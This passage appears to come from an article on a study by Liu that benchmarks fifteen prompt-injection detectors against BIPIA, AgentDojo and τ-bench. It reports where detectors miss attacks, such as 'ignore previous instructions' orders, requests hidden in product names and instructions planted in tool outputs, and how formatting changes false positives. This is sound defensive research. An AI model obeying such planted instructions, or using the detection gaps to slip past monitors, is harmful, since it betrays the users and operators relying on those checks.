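At a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections on BIPIA but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. A company that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would therefore have picked one of the worst for AgentDojo. Across all fifteen detectors, the ranking on BIPIA did not predict the ranking on AgentDojo. Even between the two agent benchmarks, the rankings were only weakly correlated.

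Liu's explanation is that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. PIGuard's training data includes 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA. The attacks in Liu's BIPIA test were not among them, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables.

A second comparison separates the effect of an attack's wording from that of the text around it. PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but in short prompts rather than tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the τ-bench outputs with these attacks and 55.8% of those with the nine attacks absent from its training data. Training on an attack's wording in short prompts therefore did not help PIGuard catch it in these tool outputs.

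Horizon-Labs is the opposite case. Liu searched five public collections in its training data and found no attacks from any of the three benchmarks. The collections do contain documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, which is the same form of input that the agent benchmarks use.

Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs "decides where a detector works". The evidence supports a weaker claim. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough training data for an audit, and the search finds only exact copies. Other detectors fit the pattern less well. Sheltron's developers say they trained it on agent inputs, yet it flagged 10.6% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs and caught only 20.1% of the attacks. Prompt Guard 2 had almost no false positives and caught more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks, although its description doesn't mention training on agent inputs.

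Detection rates also depend on the kind of attack. AgentDojo's injections tend to address the model openly, for example with an order to ignore its previous instructions. Prismor was trained on prompts with similar wording and caught 72.2% of them, but it caught only 15.2% of the plainer requests hidden in τ-bench's product names. On BIPIA, most detectors missed most of the injected requests for unrelated but harmless tasks. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector caught 39%, and the rest caught at most 20%.

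Liu also tried giving the detector more context. Two general-purpose language models received the user's request along with each tool output and classified whether the output was an attempt to make the agent do something else. At a false positive rate of 1%, they caught 54% to 78% of the attacks on the agent benchmarks. Horizon-Labs caught more, and this approach requires running a model with 7 or 8 billion weights on every output.

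### What an operator can fix

Changing how data is formatted or tagged can prevent many false positives. AgentDojo prints its records with a label before each value, such as "message:" before a message's text. When Liu removed these labels, PIGuard still caught about 74% of the attacks, and its false positive rate on a related set of outputs fell from 20.0% to 6.7%. Sheltron accepts a tag for the text's source. Tagging the τ-bench outputs as tool results, instead of using a general tag, lowered its false positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

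A poor detector is still poor after these changes. Without the labels, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

All the attacks in the study were fixed texts from public benchmarks, so the detection rates are upper limits on what the detectors would achieve against an attacker who targets them. Liu also set the 1% thresholds on the same harmless outputs used in the test, which makes the detectors look somewhat better than they would be in use. The false positive rates at the default thresholds have neither problem, though real web pages and documents are messier than the simulated records. An operator can measure these rates before using a detector, because this requires only harmless outputs from the agent's own tools.
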